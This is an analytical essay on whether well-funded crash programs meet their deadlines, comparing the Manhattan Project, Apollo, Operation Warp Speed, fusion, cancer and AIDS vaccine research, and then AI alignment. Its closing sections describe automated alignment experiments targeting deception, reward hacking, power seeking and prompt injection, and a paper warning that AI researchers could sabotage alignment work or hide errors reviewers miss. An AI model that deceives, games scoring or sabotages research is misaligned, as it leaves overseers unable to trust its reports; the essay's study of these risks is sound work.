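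In *What if NIH had been 40% smaller?*, published in *Science* in September 2025, Azoulay, Li, Sampat and Matthew Clancy used reviewers' priority scores to identify the grants that NIH would probably not have made with a 40% smaller budget. More than half of the small-molecule drugs approved in the United States since 2000 had patents that cited research from at least one of those grants. A citation doesn't prove that the drug depended on the research, and far fewer of the drugs had a direct link to such a grant. Still, if the lowest-ranked grants contributed this widely, NIH had not run out of useful research to fund, and its reviewers could not reliably tell which grants would matter.

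### From average output to an arrival date

Governments can have excellent reasons to fund research even when the money can't guarantee a result by a set date. Mansfield reviewed older studies that estimated the yearly return on an extra dollar of research at about 30 to 50 percent in the chemical industry, 40 percent or more in petroleum, and above 50 percent in agriculture. These are averages over many projects, and a few big successes can make up for many failures. A mission with one goal can't average its results this way, because it may produce valuable by-products every year and still not achieve what its sponsor asked for.

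Estimating a date from average output requires further assumptions. Suppose a breakthrough is equally likely to come in any year, and the average wait at present funding is 20 years. The chance of a breakthrough within ten years is then 39 percent. At a λ of 0.5, doubling the staff raises that chance to 51 percent, and ten times the staff raises it to 79 percent. That still leaves about one chance in five of missing the date, even though the calculation assumes no serial work.

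The 20-year figure is the weakest assumption. Patents, drug approvals and published trials come from searches that found something, so a planner can't use them to estimate the odds for a search that has never succeeded. If researchers are looking in the wrong place, as NCI's virologists largely were when they concentrated on retroviruses, the chance of success may be close to zero at any budget. The econometric studies also don't estimate how much of the remaining work must be done in sequence, because they count results per year and don't record which steps had to come first.

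## Which crash programs met their dates, and what was different?

The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed all produced what their sponsors wanted, roughly when they wanted it. All three were well funded, but so were other programs that did worse. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009) compares the bomb and the moon landing with the energy research that followed the 1973 oil embargo. From 1975 to 1980, the US government spent about $7 billion a year on energy technology, in 2008 dollars. That matched Apollo's yearly average and exceeded the Manhattan Project's $4 billion, yet people generally consider the energy program less successful.

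| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1942 | May 1961 | May 2020 |
| First success | Bomb test, July 1945 | Moon landing, July 1969 | Authorized vaccine, December 2020 |
| Early estimate of cost | $148 million | $7 billion | About $10 billion |
| Cost in dollars of the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion | About $18 billion |

### The Manhattan Project

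Physicists understood the basic science of an atomic bomb before the program began. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin in December 1938, and within months several laboratories found that each split releases more than one neutron, so a chain reaction was possible. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. The right figure was closer to 50 kilograms, which an aircraft could still carry.

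The main uncertainty was how to make the fuel. Uranium-235 is less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest. Plutonium was an alternative, but chemists had made only invisible traces of it. In 1942 the program's leaders therefore backed three ways of separating uranium and two kinds of reactor for making plutonium. They soon dropped one separation method and later added another. None of the uranium plants could do the whole job in time, so engineers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, fed the output of one into the next.

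Backing two fuels and two bomb designs also protected the schedule when one pairing proved unworkable. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium made in reactors gave off too many neutrons for the planned design, which fired one piece of fuel into another. The bomb would have blown itself apart before most of the plutonium reacted. This simpler design still worked for uranium. For plutonium, a small group had already been working on implosion, which squeezes the fuel with explosives from all sides. The laboratory reorganized around implosion and tested it successfully about a year later.

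The Manhattan Project missed its first estimate, which according to Stine ran from 1942 to 1944. The first bomb test came at least six months after that period, and the project cost about 15 times the estimate. Germany, whose possible bomb was the reason for the hurry, had surrendered two months before the test. The Army could cover the overrun because congressional leaders gave it what Stine calls essentially a "blank check", without knowing what the money was for. Few later programs could expect the same treatment.

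### Apollo

Before President Kennedy asked NASA to reach the moon, its engineers had said in writing that they could. In February 1961 a working group under George Low, who ran the agency's human spaceflight office, reported that "no invention or breakthrough" was necessary and that a landing was possible between 1968 and 1971. Logsdon's *Project Apollo* traces how the report influenced NASA's plans. Kennedy announced the goal in May, after the Soviet Union had put the first person in orbit.

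Low forecast the date well but the cost poorly. He had also lobbied for a lunar landing since 1959, so he was not neutral. A White House science committee had put the total at $34 billion to $46 billion, and NASA's deputy head told Kennedy that a crash program might cost $40 billion. The actual cost fell between Low's estimate and theirs.

Some of the science was still missing. In a July 1960 talk reprinted in *Project Apollo*, Low told manufacturers that particles from solar flares could seriously harm a crew, and that nobody knew whether people could function through long periods without gravity. But NASA already planned to measure the radiation with satellites and probes, and to use the first crewed orbital flights to see how astronauts coped with weightlessness.

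NASA tried fewer approaches in parallel than the bomb's builders did. Its engineers compared several routes on paper, including a direct flight on a giant rocket and assembly in Earth orbit. In 1962 they chose to send a small lander down from a ship in lunar orbit, and they built only that. Their main protection against delay was spare time in the schedule. In *A Feasible Approach for an Early Manned Lunar Landing*, a 1961 NASA task group planned a first attempt in 1967, while Kennedy had promised only to land before the decade was out. NASA needed the extra time after a fire killed three astronauts during a launch-pad test in January 1967, and it flew no crew for more than a year and a half.

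### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020. The goal was 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The mumps vaccine, the fastest developed until then, had taken about four years. Regulators authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 11 and Moderna's a week later, and in trials each prevented about 95 percent of symptomatic cases. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December but reached about 3 million.

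Much of the science behind the COVID-19 vaccines was years old. Researchers working on two related viruses, SARS and MERS, had learned to aim a vaccine at the spike protein, which these viruses use to enter cells, and to hold that protein in the shape antibodies need to recognize. Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Moderna's first volunteer received an injection in mid-March, two months before Operation Warp Speed began.

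Nobody knew which type of vaccine would work. Moderna and Pfizer used messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make the spike protein. No regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine before. The program's managers backed six vaccines: two made with mRNA, two that used a harmless virus to carry the gene for the spike, and two that contained the protein itself. They also paid for manufacturing before the trial results came in, knowing they might have to throw the doses away.

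Several of these bets came in late or not at all. One of the protein vaccines produced too weak a response in older adults and went back for reformulation, and the other did not get American authorization until July 2022. AstraZeneca's, which used a carrier virus, never got it. Suppose each of the three types had a 60 percent chance of producing a good vaccine in time, and the chances were independent. The chance that at least one type succeeded would be

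1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94 percent

The managers spent money on vaccines they turned out not to need, but they could not have known in May which ones those would be.

### Know-how and technological fixes

In Memorial Sloan Kettering's anniversary article, Craig Thompson argues that NASA had the physics it needed while cancer researchers lacked the biology. His argument fits all three successes fairly well. Low's worries about radiation and weightlessness show that NASA still had gaps in its knowledge, but those gaps were small and specific, unlike the ones in cancer biology in 1971.

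Richard Nelson, the economist who worked out the fighter-prototype example in 1961, made a broader version of this argument in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977). He asked why a country that could put people on the moon could not provide safety, health and good schools to many of its citizens. According to *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?* in Issues in Science and Technology, part of his answer was that nobody had strong know-how for such complicated problems, and that know-how is hard to develop without promising avenues to explore. In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2003), Nelson pointed out that progress also varies within medicine, where people had learned to cure or eliminate many diseases but had made little progress on others.

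In December 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar at Arizona State University, published three rules based on this idea in *Nature*. First, a technology is a good candidate for solving a problem if it embodies most of the link between cause and effect, so that using it provides the remedy. Second, it should have a standardized technical core, meaning a procedure or device that works in much the same way wherever people use it. Third, people should be able to agree on whether a new version is better than the last. Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* describes their main example, which contrasts childhood vaccination with teaching children to read. A vaccine protects a child in almost any clinic, whereas the success of a reading method depends on the teacher, the child and the home.

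In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz propose a way to score technologies by these rules. Experts rate each technology from 0 to 1 on each of the three rules, and a formula combines the ratings. If any rating is 0, the total is 0, and if one rating is 1, the total depends only on the other two. Multiplying the ratings satisfies both conditions. A technology rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would then score about 0.08, although its average rating is 0.63.

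The economists also concede that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without a body of theory or a standard device to improve, so his work might have scored zero under their method. If a project scores low, there is good reason not to promise a date, but the research may still be worth continuing.

### The three rules applied to fusion and cancer

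Fusion researchers understood cause and effect far better than cancer researchers did, because any machine that meets Lawson's conditions will produce useful energy. Meeting those conditions was less certain to achieve ERDA's actual goal of competitively priced power, which also depends on construction costs and the price of power from other sources. Cancer doctors in 1971 had drugs that killed dividing cells, but they didn't know what caused tumors, so they couldn't aim a drug at the cause.

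Fusion researchers had no standardized core until British physicists confirmed the Soviet tokamak results in 1969. Laboratories in several countries then built tokamaks, so they could compare results and improve on each other's machines. The triple product rose quickly, as the rule would predict. But the tokamak is a core only for confining plasma. Engineers still have no standard way to breed tritium or to build a wall that survives years of neutron bombardment. In cancer, the drug combinations for childhood leukemia were a core, which doctors adjusted from one trial to the next. The same approach did much less for most adult tumors.

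The rule about clear tests again favors fusion, at least in principle. Physicists can measure a plasma's density and temperature soon after a pulse, and they mostly agree on how to interpret the results. However, an important new test may require a new machine, which can take ten years to build, and the rule doesn't cover how long a test takes. Cancer doctors had a clear test for leukemia, because they could count the cancer cells, but much poorer tests for most adult tumors. The NCI researchers looking for cancer viruses had not set themselves a test they could fail.

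The rules are more useful for identifying the promising parts of each field than for predicting dates. Childhood leukemia fits them better than most adult cancers do, and plasma confinement fits them better than the rest of a power plant does. Progress was faster in both. But plasma confinement satisfied all three rules reasonably well after 1969, and TFTR still never reached the breakeven that planners had expected for 1981.

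### Why Apollo is a poor model for a power plant

Foray and colleagues, including Nelson, think that Manhattan and Apollo are the wrong models even for many problems that technology can help solve. New energy technologies have to compete with existing ones that powerful companies defend, which neither the bomb nor the lunar lander had to do. The federal government paid for all the research in Manhattan and Apollo, whereas energy and medicine also need private money, and investors hold back when they expect government policy to change. The economists recommend stable, long-term support for several competing technologies instead of a push for a single breakthrough.

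The American fusion program spent years building a mirror machine and shut it down on the day of its dedication, which is a good argument for stability. But stability might not have made fusion quick, and a sponsor with a deadline may not have time to let several technologies compete.

Operation Warp Speed, which came eight years after their paper, is a partial exception. Private companies did most of the development, and people were free to refuse the vaccine, so the government was not the user in the way NASA was. But it promised to buy the doses. Pfizer took no federal money for development and still had a $1.95 billion order before it knew whether its vaccine worked. Governments can therefore remove some of the commercial risk when a technology is close to working. It would be much harder to write such an order for a fusion plant whose design nobody has settled.

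### The AIDS vaccine forecast of 1984

The knowledge explanation comes largely from the moon landing and the War on Cancer, so it needs a test on another case. On April 23, 1984, Margaret Heckler, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services, announced that Robert Gallo's laboratory at NCI had found the probable cause of AIDS and a way to grow the virus in bulk. She also said of a vaccine, "We hope to have such a vaccine ready for testing in about two years" (McGinnis 1984).

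Others stated the forecast more strongly. *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), which the government issued the same day, said that a vaccine "should be ready for clinical testing" within two years and that the discovery "will lead to an effective vaccine". The Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words* now describes Heckler as hoping that a vaccine could be produced within two years, a much bolder hope than she expressed.

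Her date for testing was wrong by a little over a year. The Food and Drug Administration approved the first American trial of an AIDS vaccine in people in August 1987. But 42 years after the announcement, there is still no licensed vaccine. Hindustan Times' *Train the cell, then deploy* lists the large trials. Merck's vaccine seemed to raise the risk of infection in some men, and its trial stopped in 2007. Results from 2009 showed that a combination tested in Thailand cut infections by 31 percent, too little to bring it to market. A redesigned version had no effect in South Africa, and two more trials stopped for lack of effect in 2021 and 2023.

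In 2026 scientists reported a vaccine that led ordinary monkeys to make antibodies against many strains of HIV, though only one animal reached a protective level. Gray (2026) expects the next efficacy trial to be at least five years away. Other methods of preventing HIV now work very well, which makes an ethical vaccine trial harder to design.

In April 1984, the knowledge needed for an AIDS vaccine seemed to be in place. Researchers had the virus, could grow it, and knew several ways of making vaccines that had worked against polio and measles. They could also tell whether a vaccinated person later became infected. A panel using the Sarewitz–Nelson rules might well have given an AIDS vaccine a high score. The discovery of the virus also led quickly to a blood test. Heckler hoped the test would be widely available within about six months, and regulators approved it after about ten.

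Scientists didn't know how to make the immune system stop HIV. The virus covers itself in sugars that also appear on human cells, mutates very fast, and changes shape after it has infected a cell. Scientists learned most of this after the announcement, but there was already one strong warning in 1984, when the science journalist Judith Randal wrote in a column that nobody was known to have recovered from AIDS. She also warned that retroviruses would be difficult targets and thought a vaccine was probably six to eight years away, which was still far too optimistic (MIT Technology Review's *The Long Fight Ahead* (2010) reprints parts of the column).

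Most people who caught COVID-19 recovered, so vaccine designers had good evidence that an immune response could defeat the virus. HIV vaccine designers had no such evidence. This also limited what sponsors could gain by testing many HIV vaccines at once, because many of the candidates depended on the same unproven kind of immune response. If there is a 20 percent chance that this response can protect people at all, a sponsor who tests fifty vaccines based on it has at most a 20 percent chance of success.

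President Clinton set another date in May 1997, when he called for an AIDS vaccine within ten years and announced a new vaccine research center at NIH. The center did not produce one, but in 2020 its scientists helped design Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Some of the knowledge used in the COVID-19 vaccine program, which met its date, came from the AIDS vaccine research.

### Signs that were visible beforehand

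The AIDS case fits the knowledge explanation, but so would almost any late program, because people can always find something its scientists didn't know at the start. The same gaps seem minor when a program succeeds. If implosion had failed in 1945, historians would probably say that the Army had built plutonium factories before anyone understood plutonium. If NIF had ignited on time in 2012, people might now cite it as an engineering project based on known physics, since its simulations had predicted a large gain.

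Choosing famous cases by their outcome can also mislead. Suppose sponsors start 100 crash programs, 80 of them with the necessary knowledge in place, and half of each group finish on time. Anyone who studies only the 50 successes will find that 80 percent had the knowledge, and may conclude that this is why they succeeded, even though programs without it succeeded just as often. Adding fusion and cancer to the comparison helps only a little, because they were also chosen by their outcome. A proper test would take every crash program a government started, ask experts to judge the state of knowledge from documents written at the time, and only then look at the results.

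Documents written before the outcome was known are the best evidence available. Low's report of February 1961 is one. Logsdon stresses in *Planning for a Lunar Journey* that Kennedy approved plans based on existing knowledge. For cancer, Benno Schmidt recalled that critics of the 1971 campaign said researchers lacked the fundamental knowledge to make applied work productive. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, compared an all-out effort to trying to land on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. For fusion, GAO's auditors warned in 1979 against assuming that anyone had identified all the problems ahead.

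These warnings are somewhat less credible because many scientists who asked for more basic research would have received the money for it. Optimists also put their views in writing, and Heckler's advisers included some of the world's best virologists, so expert confidence alone is weak evidence that a program will meet or miss its date.

A more useful sign is whether planners can name the main unknowns and resolve them with small experiments before they commit to a date. Physicists could use measurements on small samples to estimate how much uranium a bomb needed, years before they had that much. Fusion researchers usually had to build the full-size machine before they could learn how well it held its heat or, at NIF, what was wrong with the target. HIV researchers can measure antibodies in a small trial, but they have to follow thousands of people for years to learn whether a vaccine prevents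 infection. The Thai trial enrolled about 16,000 people and took six years.

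## Does alignment resemble fusion or cancer research?

Alignment researchers can test many of their ideas in an afternoon, while neither fusion physicists nor cancer doctors could test their most important ideas that quickly. In most other ways, alignment looks more like cancer research than like fusion.

| | Fusion | Cancer | AI alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Energy gain | Age-adjusted death rate | Scores on many separate tests, with no agreed overall measure |
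| Length of an important experiment | Up to ten years, including building the machine | Several years for a large trial | Often minutes to weeks, but longer for failures that appear only in long tasks |
| Theory at the start | Lawson's conditions for useful fusion | A list of causes, but not what they did inside a cell | No theory that predicts how a trained system will act in new situations |
| One problem or many | One condition for the plasma, then many engineering problems | Hundreds of diseases | Many kinds of failure, perhaps with some shared causes |
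| Does the target change? | No | Tumors become resistant, but the diseases stay much the same | Yes, with each generation of AI systems |

Some alignment experiments are much faster than clinical trials. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes experiments that train a small language model for about 30 minutes on one AI chip. The Thai HIV vaccine trial took six years, about 100,000 times as long.

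But a short experiment helps only if it measures what researchers need to know. Alignment researchers mostly measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test tasks. A model can score well on a benchmark because it behaves better or because it has learned to recognize a test. Five-year cancer survival has a similar weakness, but cancer researchers could check it against the death rate. The equivalent for alignment would be how often deployed AI systems do serious harm that their developers did not intend, which nobody can count for a system that does not exist yet.

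Alignment researchers have roughly as much theory as cancer biologists had in 1971. They can list ways models misbehave, but unlike Lawson, who could calculate what a reactor needed, they can't calculate how much training or supervision would make a more capable model safe. They have better access to what they study, though. A biologist in 1971 could not read a tumor's genes, while an alignment researcher can inspect every number inside a model, change some of them, and run the model again.

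Alignment also seems to be many problems, and solving one can make another worse. Chen and his coauthors cite evidence that training a model to answer consistently can reinforce bad tendencies it already has. But they also ran week-long searches for methods that reduced ten kinds of failure together, and these succeeded on two larger models, which suggests that some of the failures share causes. The immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab is a partial parallel from cancer research, since it is approved for more than ten types of cancer but helps only some patients.

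Fusion has no real counterpart to this changing target, because deuterium behaves as it did in 1955. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, explained why this makes alignment difficult in his 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. Developers train models partly by having people approve or reject their answers. If a future model proposes 100,000 lines of code that nobody can follow, people can't tell whether to approve it. A method that works on every model available today may therefore fail on later models, where alignment matters most.

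### Wentworth's argument from cancer

In July 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that grantmakers had begun to run out of money for projects they considered promising, and he encouraged donors to give. When a reader asked about government funding, Wentworth replied that he would rather have no funding than public funding.

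Wentworth's example was the War on Cancer. He asked readers to suppose that cancer research starts out much like other medical research, and that politicians then greatly increase its funding without knowing which projects are good. He pointed to a chart in which cancer drugs pass clinical trials far less often than drugs for other diseases. So he thought it plausible that cancer funding could fall by a factor of ten with roughly the same benefit to patients, because most of the projects that lost funding would have failed anyway.

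Wentworth expected the indirect effects to be worse. He thought the typical researcher in a field has much more influence than the best researchers over which work becomes popular. If most people in the field do useless work, they will adopt standards that count it as success, and newcomers will learn those standards. Cancer research kept advancing despite this because clinical trials eventually show whether a treatment works. Alignment has no such test, so Wentworth predicted that with $100 billion a year, useless projects would soon make up more than 90 percent of the field.

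The fact Wentworth started from is correct. In 2019 Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo estimated that about 3.4 percent of cancer drug programs that enter human trials end in approval, compared with about 21 percent in other areas of medicine. At the higher rate, about 16 programs would produce as many approved drugs as 100 cancer programs do now. That is about a sixfold cut, not far from Wentworth's factor of ten. But funders could drop the other 84 programs without losing any approved drugs only if they knew in advance which 84 to drop, and the evidence on NIH grants suggests that they would not.

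Cancer drugs also fail for reasons unrelated to excess funding. Tumors become resistant, and drugs that shrink tumors in mice often do little for people. Companies try one drug against many types of tumor, and each attempt can count as a separate program. Patients with a fatal disease and few alternatives will reasonably accept a treatment that has a small chance of working. Wong and his colleagues estimated that the yearly success rate rose from 1.7 percent in 2012 to 8.3 percent in 2015, without a tenfold cut in cancer research. Companies also pay for most drug trials with their own money, so these failures are odd evidence about what happens when politicians allocate money. Wentworth conceded that trials do not correspond neatly to research projects.

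NCI's search for a cancer virus would have been a better example for him, because it had conflicts of interest and a premise that was hard to disprove. Even in that search, rival laboratories could show that a supposed human virus came from an animal. Alignment researchers often have no equivalent test for claims about how future systems will behave.

Several people in the same discussion objected. One argued that cancer research would have achieved much less with 300 perfectly coordinated people than with its large, wasteful workforce. Another said that private funders of alignment also judged applications mostly by superficial signs, so they had no great advantage over a government. A third said that machine learning makes good progress despite being a huge field with a lot of public money, perhaps because experiments quickly expose bad ideas and the main conferences reject about three-quarters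 of submitted papers.

Wentworth agreed that parts of alignment have good feedback, but replied that these are not the dangerous parts. If people can see a failure coming and measure it, they will probably fix it without much special effort. A field that rewards measurable results will neglect the failures nobody can see.

Another critic mentioned France, where the state pays for many permanent academic jobs and mathematicians have won nearly as many Fields Medals as Americans. Someone answered that mathematicians can check each other's proofs, but the mathematics in an alignment paper can be correct and still have nothing to do with real AI systems.

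The critics are right that Wentworth's cancer figures can't support a preference for no public money. His point about feedback is much stronger, but it is a reason to choose carefully what to fund. A sponsor could put most of a large budget into work that outsiders can check, and give the rest in smaller amounts to people working on problems that nobody can measure yet.

### Is alignment ready for a Manhattan Project?

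Aschenbrenner called for billion-dollar alignment projects as ambitious as Operation Warp Speed, staffed by the world's best machine learning researchers. He estimated that about 300 people worked on alignment in 2023, compared with perhaps 100,000 on machine learning in general, and that OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems had about seven members.

Aschenbrenner's most interesting argument was that slow progress on alignment is almost no evidence about whether it can be solved, because the people and money that had gone into it would not have been enough to build GPT-4. Fusion's slow progress has likewise been blamed on underfunding, and both arguments have the same weakness, because neither shows that a large budget would have succeeded. Operation Warp Speed also had years of earlier research on the spike protein to build on. Aschenbrenner thought alignment had become a similar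 kind of problem, because researchers could now experiment on capable models instead of only theorizing about them.

A year earlier, in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, van Merwijk (2022) imagined a project with dozens of top scientists and a budget in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, starting when AGI was only months or years away. He doubted that it would work under the conditions of 2022, because scientists did not agree on what the problem was and nobody had a plan that a large staff could carry out. He thought that even 40 well-funded and highly motivated top AI scientists would probably not solve the problem in a few years. He concluded that researchers should use the time before such a project to clarify the danger and narrow down the approaches.

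The commenter sanxiyn added that bomb theory was much more advanced in 1942 than alignment theory was in 2022. The physicists had two main unknowns: how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and how fast they could separate it from the rest of the uranium. If a bomb needed 50 kilograms and the plants made 50 grams a day, for example, it would be ready in 1,000 days. The uranium design was so well understood that the Army used it without a full test. Van Merwijk agreed that the difference was overwhelming.

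This simplifies the history, since the plutonium bomb nearly failed over something the physicists had not expected. But the objection still holds in 2026. Nobody can name two quantities in alignment that, once measured, would give a completion date. A sponsor can still fund a very large program without them, but its finishing date would be a target rather than a forecast.

### Serial work and Soares's 25 years

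Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave another reason to doubt a late rush. In *A note about differential technological development* he supposed that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces, each of which takes 25 years no matter how many people work on it.

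Suppose AGI is 26 years away in this model, which gives the field barely enough time to finish. If some researchers complete all 900 person-years of shareable research but also bring AGI two years closer, the field has 24 years for the remaining work, which takes 25, and it fails. Soares was answering colleagues who defended making AI more capable by arguing that it helped alignment even more. He thought the work they were speeding up was not the bottleneck.

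He expected the work of observing how current models behave to be easy to divide among researchers, and the search for the right concepts to be mostly serial. He argued that sciences often build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained in those ideas, finds better ones. He has also said that skilled alignment researchers do not combine their efforts well, because each new one tends to pursue a new direction. In terms of the research production function, he thinks λ is low and the serial share is high.

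The model is useful for showing how serial work affects a deadline, but Soares made up the numbers, and his historical examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics. One reader replied that engineering is much easier to divide up, as wartime projects showed. Another answered that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew how to solve it even in principle. The history of cancer research supports both replies. Proving what the leukemia chromosome did took 30 years, but doctors cured many children with leukemia long before anyone knew this.

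Another reply was that people may not need a complete theory of alignment. If they had a practical "craft" that worked for today's systems, they could use those systems to help align slightly better ones, and so on. This would work only if the craft stayed ahead of the systems, so it depends on AI developers moving slowly enough.

Soares's critics were also right that some alignment questions can only be studied with a capable model, just as Livermore needed the full-size laser to find out what was wrong with its fusion targets. One reader gave the example of image-recognition networks, where researchers can make sense of what the parts of a large network detect, but not the parts of a very small one trained only on handwritten digits. More capable AI can therefore make more alignment research possible while bringing the deadline closer. Fusion physicists never had that problem, because building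 a bigger tokamak did not shorten the time they had left.

### Olah's scale of difficulty

Much of this disagreement comes from different guesses about how hard alignment is. In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, posted a graph with a scale of difficulty that ran from trivial through steam engine, Apollo, and P vs. NP (a famous open question in mathematics) to impossible. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* expands the scale and explains the idea behind it, which is that since nobody knows where alignment falls, researchers can improve the odds of a good outcome by dealing first with the cases where alignment is easier and then with harder ones.

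An essay from early 2026, *How hard a problem is alignment*, estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, the rocketry that led to the moon landings took about 3.5 million, and alignment has taken 3,600 to 27,000 so far. Its author guesses that alignment is 10 to 20 percent done. That would put the total between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years, so alignment would probably be harder than steam engine safety but much easier than Apollo.

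These figures are very rough. The author got them by asking AI models, and two models given similar instructions produced ranges for alignment that barely overlapped. The essay counts only safety work for steam engines but all of the engineering for rockets, which exaggerates the gap between them. The estimate of 10 to 20 percent is a personal judgment, and it is hard to estimate how much of the work is finished when researchers don't know what is missing.

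The essay estimates that mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P vs. NP, far less than Apollo took. P vs. NP still ranks above Apollo on the essay's scale of difficulty because it requires a new idea, and nobody knows what to pay a large staff to do to find one. Apollo ranks above steam engines because it required more labor. Aschenbrenner's billion-dollar projects therefore make sense if alignment is like Apollo, but they would probably disappoint if it is like P vs. NP.

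Fusion and cancer research were both mixtures. Parts of each were like Apollo, such as enlarging tokamaks after 1969 or testing drug combinations for leukemia. In other parts, money could do little until somebody discovered something new. Alignment is probably a similar mixture. A sponsor most needs to know what share of the work is ready for a large staff, and a single label for the whole field doesn't show that.

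### Research by AI systems

The biggest difference between alignment and both older missions is that machines may do much of the research. AI systems can be copied many times, which no fusion laboratory could do with its best physicist. Chen and his coauthors, who worked at or with Anthropic, tested how much of this kind of work AI systems can already do.

The researchers chose ten failures: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination, power seeking, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored), social bias, privacy violations, hiding uncertainty, giving in to "jailbreak" prompts that disguise a harmful request, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open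 model, and posted the result on a shared forum. The rules banned training on benchmark data or imitating a stronger model.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model scored 0.6 before training and 0.9 afterward, the method closed 75 percent of the gap (0.3 / 0.4). Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of their results, so a method got zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. The team also threw out any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

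The top-scoring methods worked on all ten failures, including on a benchmark the AI researchers never saw. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behavior in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for fixing seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that for deception, the AI researchers closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent.

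The contest was unequal, and Chen and colleagues say they do not treat it as a direct comparison. The people had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the AI systems saw their scores after every attempt. The reported method was the best of about 150, so luck probably helped it. The scoring rule also put single attempts at a severe disadvantage, because missing one benchmark cancelled success on the others. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. A person who could see that result and try again might have fixed the problem in an hour.

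Comparing costs is more informative. Each AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips that trained the models. The team paid its human participants $150 an hour, so one idea that took eight hours cost $1,200. Giving the AI researchers a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

In another test, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet had used that audit to choose its best attempt, so the 65 percent is probably a little too high.

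These results cover failures that somebody had already identified and learned to measure. The team did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, while the version on Anthropic's blog has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The narrower title is more accurate. (Anthropic also sells the models that did the research, so it has a commercial reason to like the result.)

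### What automated labor can and cannot speed up

A shortage of trained people is the clearest bottleneck that automated researchers could remove. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), an earlier Anthropic project, says that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. When Congress doubled NIH's budget, universities had to hire and train scientists, and later had trouble supporting them. A company with enough chips can start a thousand copies of a model in a day and stop them a week later.

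Extra copies help less when the work is hard to divide. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research speed depends on whichever is scarcer, labor or the means of dividing the work and combining the results. Improving a robot factory, for example, takes several rounds of design and testing, and a larger staff can't skip the rounds unless it has something like an accurate simulator. Chen's experiment offers weak evidence of the same effect. When the team removed the shared forum, the five AI researchers could no longer read each other's results, and the share of the sycophancy gap they closed fell from 23 to 17 percent. The team ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

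AI researchers also can't shorten an experiment that has to run for a long time. Chen's method relied on half-hour tests, which allowed hundreds of attempts. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and observing rare ones may take many such runs. Chen and his coauthors expect alignment research to slow as it reaches these failures.

The hardest bottleneck is knowing whether an answer is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes three ways automated alignment could go wrong. The AIs doing the research could sabotage it. They could fail to find a solution, in which case people would at least know they had failed. Or they could produce a convincing solution with a serious error that nobody notices, and developers would go ahead with false confidence.

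It was clear when fusion and cancer researchers had missed their dates. Even the false claim that ZETA had achieved fusion lasted only about four months, because other scientists could measure the neutrons. With alignment, people might believe they had met the deadline when they had not.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarizes why such errors may be harder to catch when AI systems make them. Training rewards work that reviewers approve, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI systems may also make unfamiliar mistakes or offer arguments that people can't follow. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement among a thousand of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people.

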